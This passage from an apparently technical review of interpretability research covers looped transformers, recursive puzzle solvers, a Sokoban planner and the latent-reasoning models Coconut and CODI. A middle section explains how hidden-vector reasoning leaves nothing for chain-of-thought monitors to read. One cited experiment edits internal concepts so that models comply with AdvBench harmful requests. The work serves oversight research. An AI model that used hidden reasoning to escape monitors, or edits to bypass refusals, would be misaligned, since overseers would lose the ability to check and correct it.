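Wu and colleagues therefore intervened. They took the six-loop copy with the mixed pace, let it finish an eight-step question, and ran one more loop. Let $h_6$ be the state after six loops, $u$ the correct answer and $F$ the shared block. Without any intervention, the extra loop moved on to the node after $u$ in 48.2 percent of test cases. They then froze all the transformer's weights and trained a small linear map $J$ to adjust the state before the extra loop:

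$$h_7 = F\big(J(h_6)\big), \qquad J(h) = h\,(D + AB) + b$$

$D$ is a diagonal matrix, $AB$ is a matrix of rank 48, and $b$ is a vector. The map acts on each token position separately, so only the frozen block can fetch an arrow from elsewhere in the prompt.

With this map, accuracy on the next node rose to 99.6 percent. A second map, trained to make the same loop advance two nodes, reached 98.2 percent. Wu and colleagues tested both maps on graphs that were not in the training data for the model or the maps. The same weights can therefore advance one or two nodes from the same state, depending on which linear map is applied to it.

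One might object that the maps teach the model something new. To check, Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of eight-loop models, identical at the start. One model in each pair received a loss only on the final answer, while the other also received a loss on every earlier loop that rewarded one step per loop. They then fitted the same kind of map to all ten models:

| Training of the model | One node further, with a map | Two nodes further, with a map |
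|---|---|---|
| Loss on the final answer only | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Loss on every loop | 100% | 13.2% |

The model's own training matters a great deal, whereas it should matter little if the maps supplied the computation themselves. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that a map selects among computations the model has already learned. However, a more powerful map might have done better on the two-node target.

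### Where a head looks and what it reads

Attention is the obvious place to look for the mechanism, because the model finds the next node by looking up an arrow in the prompt. With $\alpha$ for a head's attention pattern (its weights over positions) and $V$ for the values it reads there, its output is

$$z = \alpha V$$

Ordinary activation patching replaces $z$ and so moves both at once. Wu and colleagues patched them separately, using two runs on different graphs whose arrows occupy the same positions in the prompt. Run 1 has reached node C, and its graph contains the arrow C → D. Run 2 has reached node A, and its graph contains A → B and C → E. Both runs use the one-node map, so without patching they answer D and B. The two possible patches into run 2 are

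$$\text{pattern patch: } z = \alpha_1 V_2, \qquad \text{output patch: } z = \alpha_1 V_1$$

The pattern patch makes the head in run 2 attend to the same place as in run 1, the arrow leaving C. The head still reads run 2's graph there, so the answer should become E. The output patch inserts what the head had already read in run 1, so the answer should become D.

| Patch into run 2 | The head looks at | In the graph of | Predicted answer | Small models | Ouro |
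|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | The arrow leaving C | Run 2 | E | 77.8% | 71.1% |
| Output | The arrow leaving C | Run 1 | D | 80.9% | 93.8% |

The percentages show how often the predicted answer appeared. Neither run gives E on its own, so a patch that only copied an answer from one run to the other could not produce E.

For the small models, Wu and colleagues patched one head in each of three copies chosen for their mixed pace. For Ouro-2.6B, they wrote the task in words, with ten sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob", and asked who holds the letter after a given number of transfers. They fine-tuned the model lightly on this task and patched sixteen heads in the fourth and last loop. When they used patterns from a different loop, E appeared in none of the 256 cases. A head's pattern in one loop therefore cannot replace its pattern in another, even though the weights are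 identical.

### How much of the steering goes through attention?

The fine-tuning on Ouro covered questions of up to four transfers. For longer questions, Wu and colleagues again froze the weights and trained a linear map to steer the model, applying it before loops 2, 3 and 4. On 256 questions with eight transfers, the model answered none correctly without the map and 251 with it. When they ran the model without the map but gave the sixteen heads their patterns from the steered run on the same question, it answered 248 correctly. Patching the patterns from the unsteered run into the steered one reduced the score to zero. The unsteered model also scored zero when they patched in only the steered values, or steered patterns from another loop or an unrelated graph.

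The figure of 248 is easy to overinterpret because the sixteen heads sit in the last seven of Ouro's 192 virtual layers. By then, the steered run has probably computed who holds the letter, and its heads may simply be attending to that person's name. In that case, the patch transfers the result of the steered computation, and the eight-step walk could depend on much more than these attention patterns.

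The small models provide a cleaner test because the map acts just before the single loop under study. Substituting steered attention patterns at the answer position raised one-node accuracy from 39.2 to 61.6 percent, while substituting unsteered patterns lowered it from 99.7 to 68.1 percent. The patterns therefore account for part of the effect, and the rest passes through other parts of the state. Wu and colleagues also exchanged patterns between runs with the one-node and two-node maps, in all second-layer heads and at all positions. This raised two-node answers from 0.1 to 65.9 percent in one direction and one-node answers from 0.5 to 78.5 percent in the other. Attention thus affects how far the loop advances as well as which arrow it reads.

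### Control fades when repeated

With the one-node map applied before each of two extra loops, the model still reached the correct node in 93.6 percent of cases. On a new set of graphs, accuracy at the third extra loop was 56.3 percent with the one-node map and 23.6 percent with the two-node map. After eight loops with a mixture of the two maps, accuracy was 10.1 percent, about the same as guessing among ten nodes.

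Each map was trained to adjust the state after loop 6, but a steered loop produces a state that was not in the map's training data. Training a map for repeated use extends the range of loops over which it works but does not remove the limit. On separate eight-node models, maps trained this way over loops 1 to 16 reached 97.4 percent accuracy on held-out cycles at loops 9 to 16, but only 35.1 percent at loops 17 to 32.

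A map also seems to repeat better when it advances the same number of nodes per loop as the model does without steering. In three of the six-loop copies, the unsteered readings had advanced two nodes per loop. On these copies, using the two-node map twice worked in 85 to 98 percent of cases, while using the one-node map twice worked in 18 to 23 percent.

### Why the average can stay the same

These results are compatible with lens maps that repeat across iterations. Imagine a head that always looks up the arrow leaving the current node. In one prompt, that node might be A at loop 3 and B at loop 4, so the head looks at different positions. But the prompts list the arrows in random order, so over many prompts each of the ten arrows is equally likely to be the relevant one at either loop. If $\alpha_j^{(t)}$ is the weight on arrow $j$ at loop $t$, then

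$$\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha_j^{(3)}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha_j^{(4)}\big] = \tfrac{1}{10}, \qquad \text{although } \alpha^{(3)} \neq \alpha^{(4)} \text{ in each prompt}$$

The Jacobian lens averages derivatives over prompts, and part of a head's derivative is proportional to its attention weights. The weights and the mean response can therefore stay constant while the state determines what the head retrieves. Wu and colleagues did not test Huginn, but its later iterations may well repeat the same lookups too, since its attention settles along with the state.

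The head in this example has the same role in loops 3 and 4 but reads different positions, so a circuit diagram showing the positions it reads at loop 3 would be wrong for loop 4. A head's role may also change between loops, because the one-node and two-node maps make the same block do different things. Testing whether a head keeps its role requires patching it at each loop.

### Small networks that solve puzzles

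Small recursive puzzle solvers offer another way to study the question, because researchers can compare every state with the puzzle's known solution. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes the two best-known designs. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) learns from about a thousand examples and solves 55.0 percent of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) reduces HRM to one two-layer network with 5 million parameters and solves 87.4 percent. A more recent diffusion-based iterative model solves 99.9 percent.

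HRM and TRM both alternate between two states, a working state $z_L$ and an answer state $z_H$. With $e$ for the encoded puzzle, the updates are

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\; z_H + e), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\; z_L)$$

The output layer reads only the answer state, $z_H$. *Less is More* (2025), the paper that introduced TRM, shows an example in which both the answer state and the working state are decoded into digits. The answer state closely resembles the solved grid, while the working state decodes to a grid with repeated digits in its rows.

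HRM uses different networks for $f_L$ and $f_H$, but TRM uses the same network for both. Any difference between TRM's two kinds of update must therefore come from the network's inputs. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, measured such a difference by adding noise to the state at one cell of a puzzle and recording how much of the resulting change stayed nearby. On mazes, 58 percent of the change stayed within one cell along the path for the answer state, but only 3.2 percent did for the working state, compared with 2.6 percent expected by chance. When they followed the answer state into the next cycle, the share fell to 3.9 percent, so changes that begin locally soon spread across the maze. The difference was much smaller on Sudoku, where the shares were 19.3 percent for the answer state and 15.4 percent for the working state, with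 11.1 percent expected by chance.

Miyanishi and Morimura also trained SAEs on each state and switched off single features. Some features mattered mainly for a particular pair of 3 × 3 boxes in a Sudoku or for certain corridors in a maze. But they trained the SAEs at only one selected point in the recursion, so it's unclear whether the features mean the same thing at other points.

*Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* tracks SAE features throughout TRM's run on Sudoku-Extreme. It reports that the model forms a hypothesis about the solution early, and the features then settle into a roughly periodic pattern that mostly stabilises the answer. This pattern doesn't necessarily mean that the model is still solving the puzzle, because a loop that has settled can keep cycling through the same states.

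### Sudden solutions and rival attractors

HRM's training relies on the assumption that the state stops changing once the puzzle is solved. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that this assumption often fails on very easy puzzles. When they blanked one row or a single cell of a complete grid, HRM kept the correct answer only about 75 percent of the time, and it sometimes never found the one missing digit. They attribute the failure to HRM's training data, which contained only very hard puzzles. Adding partly solved versions of these puzzles removed the problem and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0 to 59.9 percent.

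Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's error falls smoothly with each iteration. On a single puzzle, it drops quickly at first, stays level for a long time and then, if the model succeeds, falls to zero almost at once. Ren and Liu attribute the plateau to attractors, states towards which nearby states move. In one example, they started the model from many points on a plane through two attractors, one correct and one false. Runs that started nearer the correct attractor reached the solution in one or two iterations, while those that started nearer the false one stayed there for many iterations or for good. The false attractor had fewer rule violations (repeated digits in a row, column or box) than the states around it, so the model had to make the grid slightly worse before it could leave.

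They conclude that HRM guesses rather than reasons. To support this, they relabelled the digits in each puzzle to create nine equivalent versions and took a majority vote over HRM's answers, which increased accuracy from 55.0 to 73.2 percent. Combining this with the easier training puzzles and votes from ten training checkpoints gave 96.9 percent. TRM also benefits from repeated attempts. In *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning*, Corbett, Sood and colleagues (2026) added noise to a trained recursive model's states and used its own stopping signal to favour promising runs. This raised accuracy from 85.9 to 98.0 percent without retraining.

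But a systematic search can also get stuck and benefit from a fresh start, so these gains do not show that the model is guessing. A sudden solution also does not mean that the algorithm changed at that iteration, because a program that tries one candidate after another runs the same code each time and can still go from no solution to a correct one in a single step.

Many of the apparent failures are unfinished runs. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two TRM variants on 1,000 especially hard Sudokus for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. The share solved rose from 59.2 to 87.5 percent for the variant with attention, and from 74.4 to 91.9 percent for the one that uses MLPs instead. In 99.3 percent of the attention variant's late successes, the answer state changed more when the model reached the solution than at any earlier step, and it then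 settled.

States that never reached a solution were still moving strongly at step 512, which suggests that failed runs don't rest at a fixed point, at least in TRM. *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* reports that failed runs level off at stable attractors with high loss, but the loss can stay level while the state keeps moving. The two-dimensional projections that Ren and Liu used to classify HRM's runs can also hide this movement.

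Krishna and colleagues also found that in unfinished runs of the attention variant, a random change one ten-thousandth the size of the state eventually grew as large as the state itself. A patch could therefore alter the outcome just by disturbing the run, regardless of the information it carried. Random patches of the same size would control for this.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

The most detailed account of an iterated network is of DRC, an older design that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. DRC has three convolutional layers that run three times before every move. These repeats, called ticks, receive no new view of the board, so they refine a state much as loops do, although the network also carries its state from move to move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, one per channel.

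Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The probes did far better on the network's state than on the raw board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, which can be read as a plan. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five moves, this decoded plan improved over the 15 additional ticks. They had trained the probes only on the last tick before a move, so the network must represent its plan in much the same way at the other ticks.

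To test whether the agent follows this plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent then solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases when the vectors concerned its own path, and in 56 to 81 percent when they concerned a box's path. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in 28 to 34 percent and 4 to 32 percent of cases, respectively.

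Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another trained DRC network and found that it can be read without a probe because individual channels represent directions. A high value in a "down" channel at a square means that a box or the player will move down from there. They identified 59 such path channels out of 96. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the share of solved levels by 57.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3 points, so the difference is not only due to the number of channels erased.

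Taufeeque and colleagues also changed path channels to make the agent choose a different action. This worked in 86.3 percent of cases for box channels and 53.2 percent for player channels, compared with 82.5 percent for box probes and 20.7 percent for player probes. They argue that the probes also pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan. The poor result for player probes contrasts with Bush and colleagues' success, but Bush and colleagues repeated their edits throughout specially designed levels, while Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change single moves in ordinary play.

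Because the channels have clear meanings, Taufeeque and colleagues could read the planning rule from the weights that connect them. At each tick, these weights extend a route forward from a box and backward from a target. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it. When there are two possible routes, the channels for different directions suppress one another until only the stronger remains active. When the researchers removed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

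Here the same rule runs at every tick, and the state determines which routes it extends or erases. Because the rule stays the same, researchers can predict the agent's behaviour on boards larger than any in training. Taufeeque and colleagues reasoned that stronger extension weights should stabilise longer routes. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 allowed the agent, trained only on 10 × 10 boards, to solve a 40 × 40 level.

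## Can the vectors of latent-reasoning models be decoded and causally tested?

Researchers can check a decoded Sokoban plan against the moves that follow. They can rarely check a language model's reasoning this way, but most current models write their reasoning out, and developers use that text for monitoring. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute, describes a typical arrangement in which one AI model reviews another's actions and reasoning text to stop it before it causes harm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring the reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warns that this misses some misbehaviour and that developers' design decisions could undermine it. A model that reasons in hidden vectors leaves no reasoning text for a monitor to read.

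Ordinary models already do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties AISI's monitoring research tracks are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it reached about 6 minutes. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that Astra uses recurrent depth, as Huginn does. Recurrent depth may or may not explain the jump, but *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study, found that some changes in architecture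 improve unwritten reasoning.

If researchers could decode the hidden vectors, a monitor could read those instead of written reasoning. For this to work, the decoded content would also have to determine the answer, so a lens reading needs a causal test. Researchers have tried both decoding and causal tests on Coconut and CODI, and the results seem to conflict.

### How Coconut and CODI learn to use latent vectors

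Coconut's staged training replaces the steps of a written solution with latent vectors, starting with the first step. For example, a solution might have the steps 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. In the first latent stage, the model reads the question, produces one latent vector and must then write the second and third steps. In the next stage, it produces two vectors and writes only the third step. The loss never requires the first vector to contain 8.

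CODI has no stages. It trains the written mode and the latent mode, which usually has six vectors, with a single loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{words}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} + \big\lVert \mathrm{sg}(h_{\text{words}}) - h_{\text{latent}} \big\rVert_1$$

The first term covers the written steps and the answer, and the second covers only the answer that follows the latent vectors. In the third term, $h_{\text{words}}$ and $h_{\text{latent}}$ are the hidden activations just before the answer in the two modes. The stop-gradient operator, sg, ensures that this term changes only the latent mode. Here too, no term specifies what any single latent vector should contain.

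A run has a prompt phase, a latent phase and an answer phase. Each latent position produces a vector that becomes the next input, and it also leaves attention keys and values at every layer, which later positions can use. CODI's answer phase begins with an ordinary marker token instead of a latent vector, so it can get information from the latent phase only through these keys and values. It can also attend to the prompt, so if patching a latent vector has no effect, the model may have used information from the prompt instead.

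Patching therefore has to cover all three phases. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) patches every input position, the marker that opens the latent phase, six latent vectors and two answer-phase positions, each at four depths, so a problem with three inputs needs 48 patches per corrupted example. The kind of intervention also matters. *Latent Reasoning Sprint #4* reports that steering CODI worked through the stored keys and values but not through the hidden state.

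### Intermediate results in a small Llama model

In a short project, a small team trained a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B on about 40 million tokens of school mathematics and common-sense questions. They taught the same model to answer directly, after written reasoning, or after six latent steps. This gave them a fairer baseline than a separately trained direct-answer model, which would never have seen the written solutions.

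| Test | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.7% | 42.1% | 41.6% |
| MultiArith | 67.8% | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| SVAMP | 45.8% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.2% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The latent steps helped on all three arithmetic tests, though by less than five points on two of them, and made no difference on common-sense questions.

To examine the latent vectors, the researchers used 1,000 word problems built from 20 templates. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits another 2. The model should compute 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth. Across the whole set, it gave the intermediate results a high probability at these two vectors, even when the model's answer was wrong. The final answer did not appear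 in any of the latent vectors. The researchers attributed this to the training solutions, which omit the last step.

The team then replaced single vectors with averages taken from other prompts. Accuracy did not change when those prompts had the same intermediate results as the original. When the intermediate results differed, accuracy fell, but only if the third or fifth vector was replaced. This matches the lens results, and the unchanged accuracy in the first case also shows that the stored result carries over from one word problem to another.

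A fall in accuracy could mean that the replacement merely disrupted the model. So the team replaced the fifth vector with an average vector for a different second result and looked for a specific new answer. For instance, replacing the vector for 16 with one for 20 should change 8 + 16 = 24 into 8 + 20 = 28. The predicted answer appeared much more often than with a random vector, but still not very often. The model still had access to the prompt, which implied the original answer.

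To test how well the model can solve problems from its latent vectors without the prompt's numbers, the team averaged the prompt's activations over 50 versions of each template with different numbers. This removed the numbers but kept the structure of the problem, and accuracy fell from 55 percent to almost zero. Restoring the original latent vectors raised it to about 20 percent. Averaged vectors from other prompts with the same intermediate results worked just as well, while vectors with the wrong results did not help. The stored numbers are therefore enough for roughly a third of the problems the model normally solves. For the rest, it also needs the numbers in the prompt, and the team saw signs that it partly computes the results while processing the prompt.

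### Do some steps store and others compute?

Earlier work on a GPT-2 version of CODI proposed that even latent steps store numbers and odd steps compute. *Latent Reasoning Sprint 1*, a follow-up on the Llama model, found numerical results among the lens's top tokens most often at steps 2 and 4. The lens's predictions had higher entropy at steps 3 and 5, which the post interprets as a sign of computation.

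The original team instead found the results in the *third* and *fifth* vectors, but this is probably a difference in numbering. The team counts the vector formed at the opening marker as the first, whereas the follow-up appears to count it as position 0. The team's third and fifth vectors would then be the follow-up's steps 2 and 4, and both would have found the stored results in the same places. *Latent Reasoning Sprint 1* overlooks this and attributes the damage from patching the third and fifth vectors to the computation it places at steps 3 and 5.

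Patching provides good evidence for storage. The evidence for computation is much weaker, since high entropy shows only that the lens does not favor one token, which would also happen if the lens could not decode the state. The patching results are still compatible with computing steps. Replacing the vectors at the other positions with averages from different problems did not reduce accuracy, which could mean that those vectors held something common to all the problems, such as the state of a general procedure, or that they did nothing. Random vectors in the last two positions did not reduce accuracy either, so at least the end of the latent phase seems to be unused on these problems.

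### Why a tuned lens did worse on latent vectors

*Latent Reasoning Sprint 1* also compared two tuned lenses. One learned its corrections from ordinary text positions in 500 GSM8K problems, the other from CODI's latent vectors. The second lens was worse at reading latent vectors, although it was trained on them. It mostly repeated the final layer's prediction, and from the sixth vector onwards it always returned the marker that ends the reasoning. A lens trained only on odd steps returned numbers even at positions before latent reasoning began, while one trained only on even steps returned many words and line breaks. A later test by the same author confirmed that the lens trained on latent vectors did not transfer to ordinary activations.

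The post suggests that the second lens overfitted, and that latent vectors remain close enough to ordinary text activations for a lens trained on text to fit them. Overfitting is plausible because each correction matrix for this model has more than four million entries. If the second lens was also trained on 500 problems with six vectors each, it learned from only 3,000 vectors per layer.

The training target may also be a problem, because a tuned lens learns to imitate the model's final output, which isn't trained to mean anything during latent steps. *Latent Reasoning Sprint #4* found that the direction of greatest variation in CODI's hidden states correlates strongly with the end-of-reasoning marker at every latent position. A lens trained to predict the output at these positions could easily learn about the marker instead of the arithmetic.

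The lens trained on text appeared to find the final answer, which the logit lens had missed. In the post's example, however, this answer is 10, while the correct answer to the problem about the team is 24. The 10 might be the model's own mistake (8 + 2), but without a patching test, its appearance in the lens does not show that the model computed an answer in its latent vectors.

### Following one value through a polynomial

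Liang and Pan trained much smaller CODI models, with three layers and two attention heads, on a task where every intermediate value is known:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

With inputs 3, 20 and 4, the second value $s_2$ is 11, the remainder when 3 × 20 + 1 = 61 is divided by 50. The answer is 11 × 4 + 1 = 45. This is a two-hop problem, and $s_2$ is the intermediate value the model has to compute.

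The logit lens gave $s_2$ an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at the six latent vectors, and linear probes decoded it almost perfectly at all six. The last input, $x_3$, could not be decoded there but could be decoded just before the answer. When Liang and Pan corrupted $x_3$, restoring the clean state at a latent position never repaired the answer, while restoring it at the answer position after the second layer always did. When they corrupted $x_2$, a patch at the first latent vector repaired about 80 percent of answers, and one at the second repaired about 70 percent in the earlier layers. Patches at later vectors repaired none. The model thus keeps $s_2$ in its latent vectors, reads $x_3$ directly from the prompt and combines the two at the end.

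Liang and Pan ran two further experiments. In the first, they took pairs of prompts with the same $x_3$ but different $s_2$ and moved the state at one position from one run to the other. In the second, they stopped the answer position from attending to all but one part of the latent phase and its markers.

| Position | Swap gives the other prompt's answer | Accuracy with only this position visible |
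|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Vector 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Vector 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Vector 3 | Not stated | 94% |
| Vector 4 | Not stated | 80% |
| Vector 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Vector 6 | 0% | 28% |
| Closing marker | 0% | 4% |

Liang and Pan conclude from the swaps that the later vectors are not the main route from $s_2$ to the answer. But vector 5 alone supports 47 percent accuracy (second column), so it holds a usable copy of $s_2$. Swapping vector 1 also changes everything computed from it, whereas swapping vector 5 leaves the copies in vectors 1 to 4 intact. Some of the decline down the table therefore comes from redundancy, which single patches underestimate in latent steps as they do in loops. Swapping vectors 3 to 6 together would show how much of the decline redundancy explains.

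In the first row, patching the opening marker after the second layer corrected the answer in every case where $x_2$ had been corrupted, and probes could already decode $s_2$ there. So the model computes $s_2$ in an ordinary pass over the prompt, before it feeds back any vectors, and on two-hop problems the latent phase mostly stores a result.

### When CODI skips the steps

Three-hop problems provide better evidence of sequential reasoning. In most of the models Liang and Pan trained, $s_2$ became decodable early in the latent phase and $s_3$ near its end, and patching affected the two at correspondingly different positions. In some runs, only $s_3$ appeared.

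With four or more hops, the full sequence could no longer be decoded, only the last one or two intermediate values. On a seven-hop problem, for example, $s_6$ appeared in the early vectors and $s_7$ in the later ones, but $s_2$ to $s_5$ did not appear. The same was true at 31 hops, where giving the model anywhere from one to twenty latent vectors, or up to seven layers, did not produce a longer sequence.

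Arithmetic with modulus 50 makes this possible because it often discards information. If a multiplier $x$ shares a factor with the modulus $m$, several old values lead to the same new one:

$$\text{number of possible values of } s x \bmod m \;=\; \frac{m}{\gcd(x, m)}$$

Multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible values out of 50. After two 10s in a row, the state is always 11, whatever came before:

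$$10\,(10s + 1) + 1 = 100s + 11 \equiv 11 \pmod{50}$$

Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50, so four steps in a row without such a loss occur only about 3 percent of the time. A model that relies mainly on the last few inputs will therefore usually be right. It takes a shortcut by skipping early steps, but those steps often have no effect on the answer.

Liang and Pan found that accuracy dropped sharply with a prime modulus such as 41, where no multiplier loses information and every input affects the answer. The last intermediate value could also no longer be decoded. They saw the same pattern on a task without arithmetic, where the model applies a series of lookup functions. CODI tracked the last value when some of the functions merged several states into one, but when none did, that value could not be decoded on long problems. These failures are hard to interpret because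 a model that has not learned a task has no correct intermediate values to decode. They show the limits of what CODI learned but are weak evidence of how it would reason if it succeeded.

### Perturbing and swapping Coconut's vectors

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, reached a far more negative conclusion about Coconut. They fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each on ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, and had them reason either in words or in five latent vectors. If the vectors carry the reasoning, changing them should change the answer.

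In their perturbation experiments, Zhang and colleagues used linear probes to find a concept in the model's hidden states, then moved each state just far enough for the probe to stop detecting it. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the concept was harmfulness, and an edit succeeded if GPT-4o judged that the model had complied with the request. In a separate experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, they gave the model each question with the written reasoning or latent vectors from another question.

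| Model | Successful edits on AdvBench: words / latent | MMLU accuracy before and after swap: words | MMLU accuracy before and after swap: latent | Answers changed by swap: words / latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0% / 5.0% | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 52.8% / 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.9% / 0% | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 73.1% / 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.9% / 9.6% | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 62.3% / 11.4% |
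| Falcon 3 7B | 11.9% / 0% | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 74.9% / 23.1% |

A test on personality gave a similar result. When Zhang and colleagues tried to make Qwen answer in a happy tone, editing its written reasoning raised the success rate from 8 to 94 percent, while editing its latent vectors raised it only from 7.5 to 9.5 percent. They conclude that Coconut's vectors are placeholders and that the base model produces the answers.

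The swap is the clearest of these experiments. Using vectors from an unrelated question changed between 8 and 23 percent of answers but left accuracy almost unchanged in all four models, so the content of the vectors hardly mattered for accuracy on MMLU.

The perturbation results are harder to interpret. The models learned to use latent vectors on logic problems, and there is no reason to expect those vectors to control whether a model refuses a harmful request. Editing written reasoning also probably changes many more positions than editing five vectors. For Qwen on AdvBench, the two success rates are close, contrary to the general claim that editing words works much better.

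The comparison with written reasoning also has a weakness, because reasoning written for another question may state an answer outright, and a model that copies that answer will get the original question wrong. The large drop in accuracy shows that the model follows the text it is given, but not that it reasons through that text.

### Does Coconut learn shortcuts?

Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions skewed so that option C was correct about 75 percent of the time. When the resulting Coconut model made a mistake on a balanced test, it chose C about 70 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for a model trained on balanced data.

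On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, researchers trained a model with added text that was closely related to the correct answer but didn't state it. The model's accuracy was almost 100 percent when the added text pointed to the right answer, 13 percent when there was no added text, and nearly zero when the text pointed to a wrong answer. A Coconut model trained without such texts stayed slightly above 60 percent in every condition.

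The latent vectors may not explain why the added text causes so many errors. Zhang and colleagues point out that these errors rose from 20 percent after the first epoch, when the model still reasoned entirely in words, to nearly 100 percent from the second epoch onward, when latent vectors were introduced. But the second epoch also gave the model another full round of training on the misleading data. The proper control would be a model that continued to reason in words for the same number of epochs, but they compared only Coconut models trained on different data.

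They also show that Coconut's latent vectors lie far from the embeddings of ordinary words, and take this as a sign that the vectors have little readable meaning. But this distance is weak evidence, because the vectors come from the last layer and the embeddings enter at the first. The vectors lie just as far away in a model without Coconut training. Llama's CODI vectors also come from the last layer, yet the logit lens recovered numbers from them.

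### Do training and task explain the disagreement?

The difference in task probably explains much of the difference in results. The CODI models were trained and tested on arithmetic, where intermediate results are useful. The Coconut models were trained on logic, but their swap test used general-knowledge questions, which a model can often answer from recall in one pass. Even the Llama model with CODI gained nothing from its latent steps on common-sense questions. Swapping its vectors there would probably have changed little, but that wouldn't show that the same vectors store nothing in arithmetic.

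Swapping vectors between problems in ProsQA, a logic test that requires planning, would have been a stronger test of whether Coconut uses them. In Zhang and colleagues' reproduction of the original GPT-2 results, Coconut scored 96.3 percent on ProsQA, compared with 77.7 percent for written reasoning. On GSM8K it scored 34.2 percent, compared with 42.0 percent for written reasoning. If the swaps left Coconut's ProsQA accuracy intact, the claim that it ignores the vectors would be much harder to dispute.

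Training may matter as well. The intermediate values remained decodable when Liang and Pan removed the loss that pulls CODI's latent mode towards its written mode, but disappeared when they also removed the training on written solutions. So CODI's vectors seem to be readable because the model practises writing out the steps with the same weights throughout training. Coconut starts with written steps but drops them stage by stage. In Zhang and colleagues' version, each stage lasted one epoch, compared with five in the original, so the models had less time to learn to put anything useful in the vectors. They argue that larger pretrained models need fewer epochs.

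The experiments have not separated these explanations, because method, task, model size and type of intervention all vary at once. Chang, Bai and colleagues, in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, report that latent vectors encode compressed and faithful versions of reasoning steps, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, examine Coconut and CODI together. An experiment could isolate the effect of the training method by training the same base model with both methods on the same arithmetic problems, then swapping vectors between problems whose intermediate results are equal and between problems whose intermediate results differ.

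The success at decoding CODI is encouraging for monitoring, but limited. In both CODI studies, the researchers knew which numbers to look for, and each number was a single token. A monitor would have to recognise content that nobody specified in advance. The researchers who ran the Llama experiments also suspect that CODI is an easy case because it learns to reason in words at the same time. They expect that models trained only by reinforcement learning, without written solutions to imitate, could develop representations that are harder to decode with the logit lens.

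## How are the states of an image generator decoded when they change at every denoising step?

The lenses used on looped and latent-reasoning models all turn intermediate states into ranked lists of tokens. An image diffusion model has no vocabulary to rank. Its only output is a noise estimate at each step. Researchers can convert this estimate into a picture, but the picture shows little in the early steps and nothing about individual layers, so they have mostly used SAEs.

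### The predicted clean image

A noisy training picture $x_t$ is a weighted sum of a clean picture $x_0$ and random noise $\epsilon$. In the version that Huang, Zhuo and colleagues give in *TIDE* (2025), the squares of the two weights add up to 1:

$$x_t = s_t\,x_0 + n_t\,\epsilon, \qquad s_t^2 + n_t^2 = 1$$

The weight $s_t$ is near 1 when there is little noise and near 0 when there is almost nothing else. Putting the network's estimate $\epsilon_\theta$ in place of the true noise and solving for the picture gives the predicted clean image:

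$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - n_t\,\epsilon_\theta}{s_t}$$

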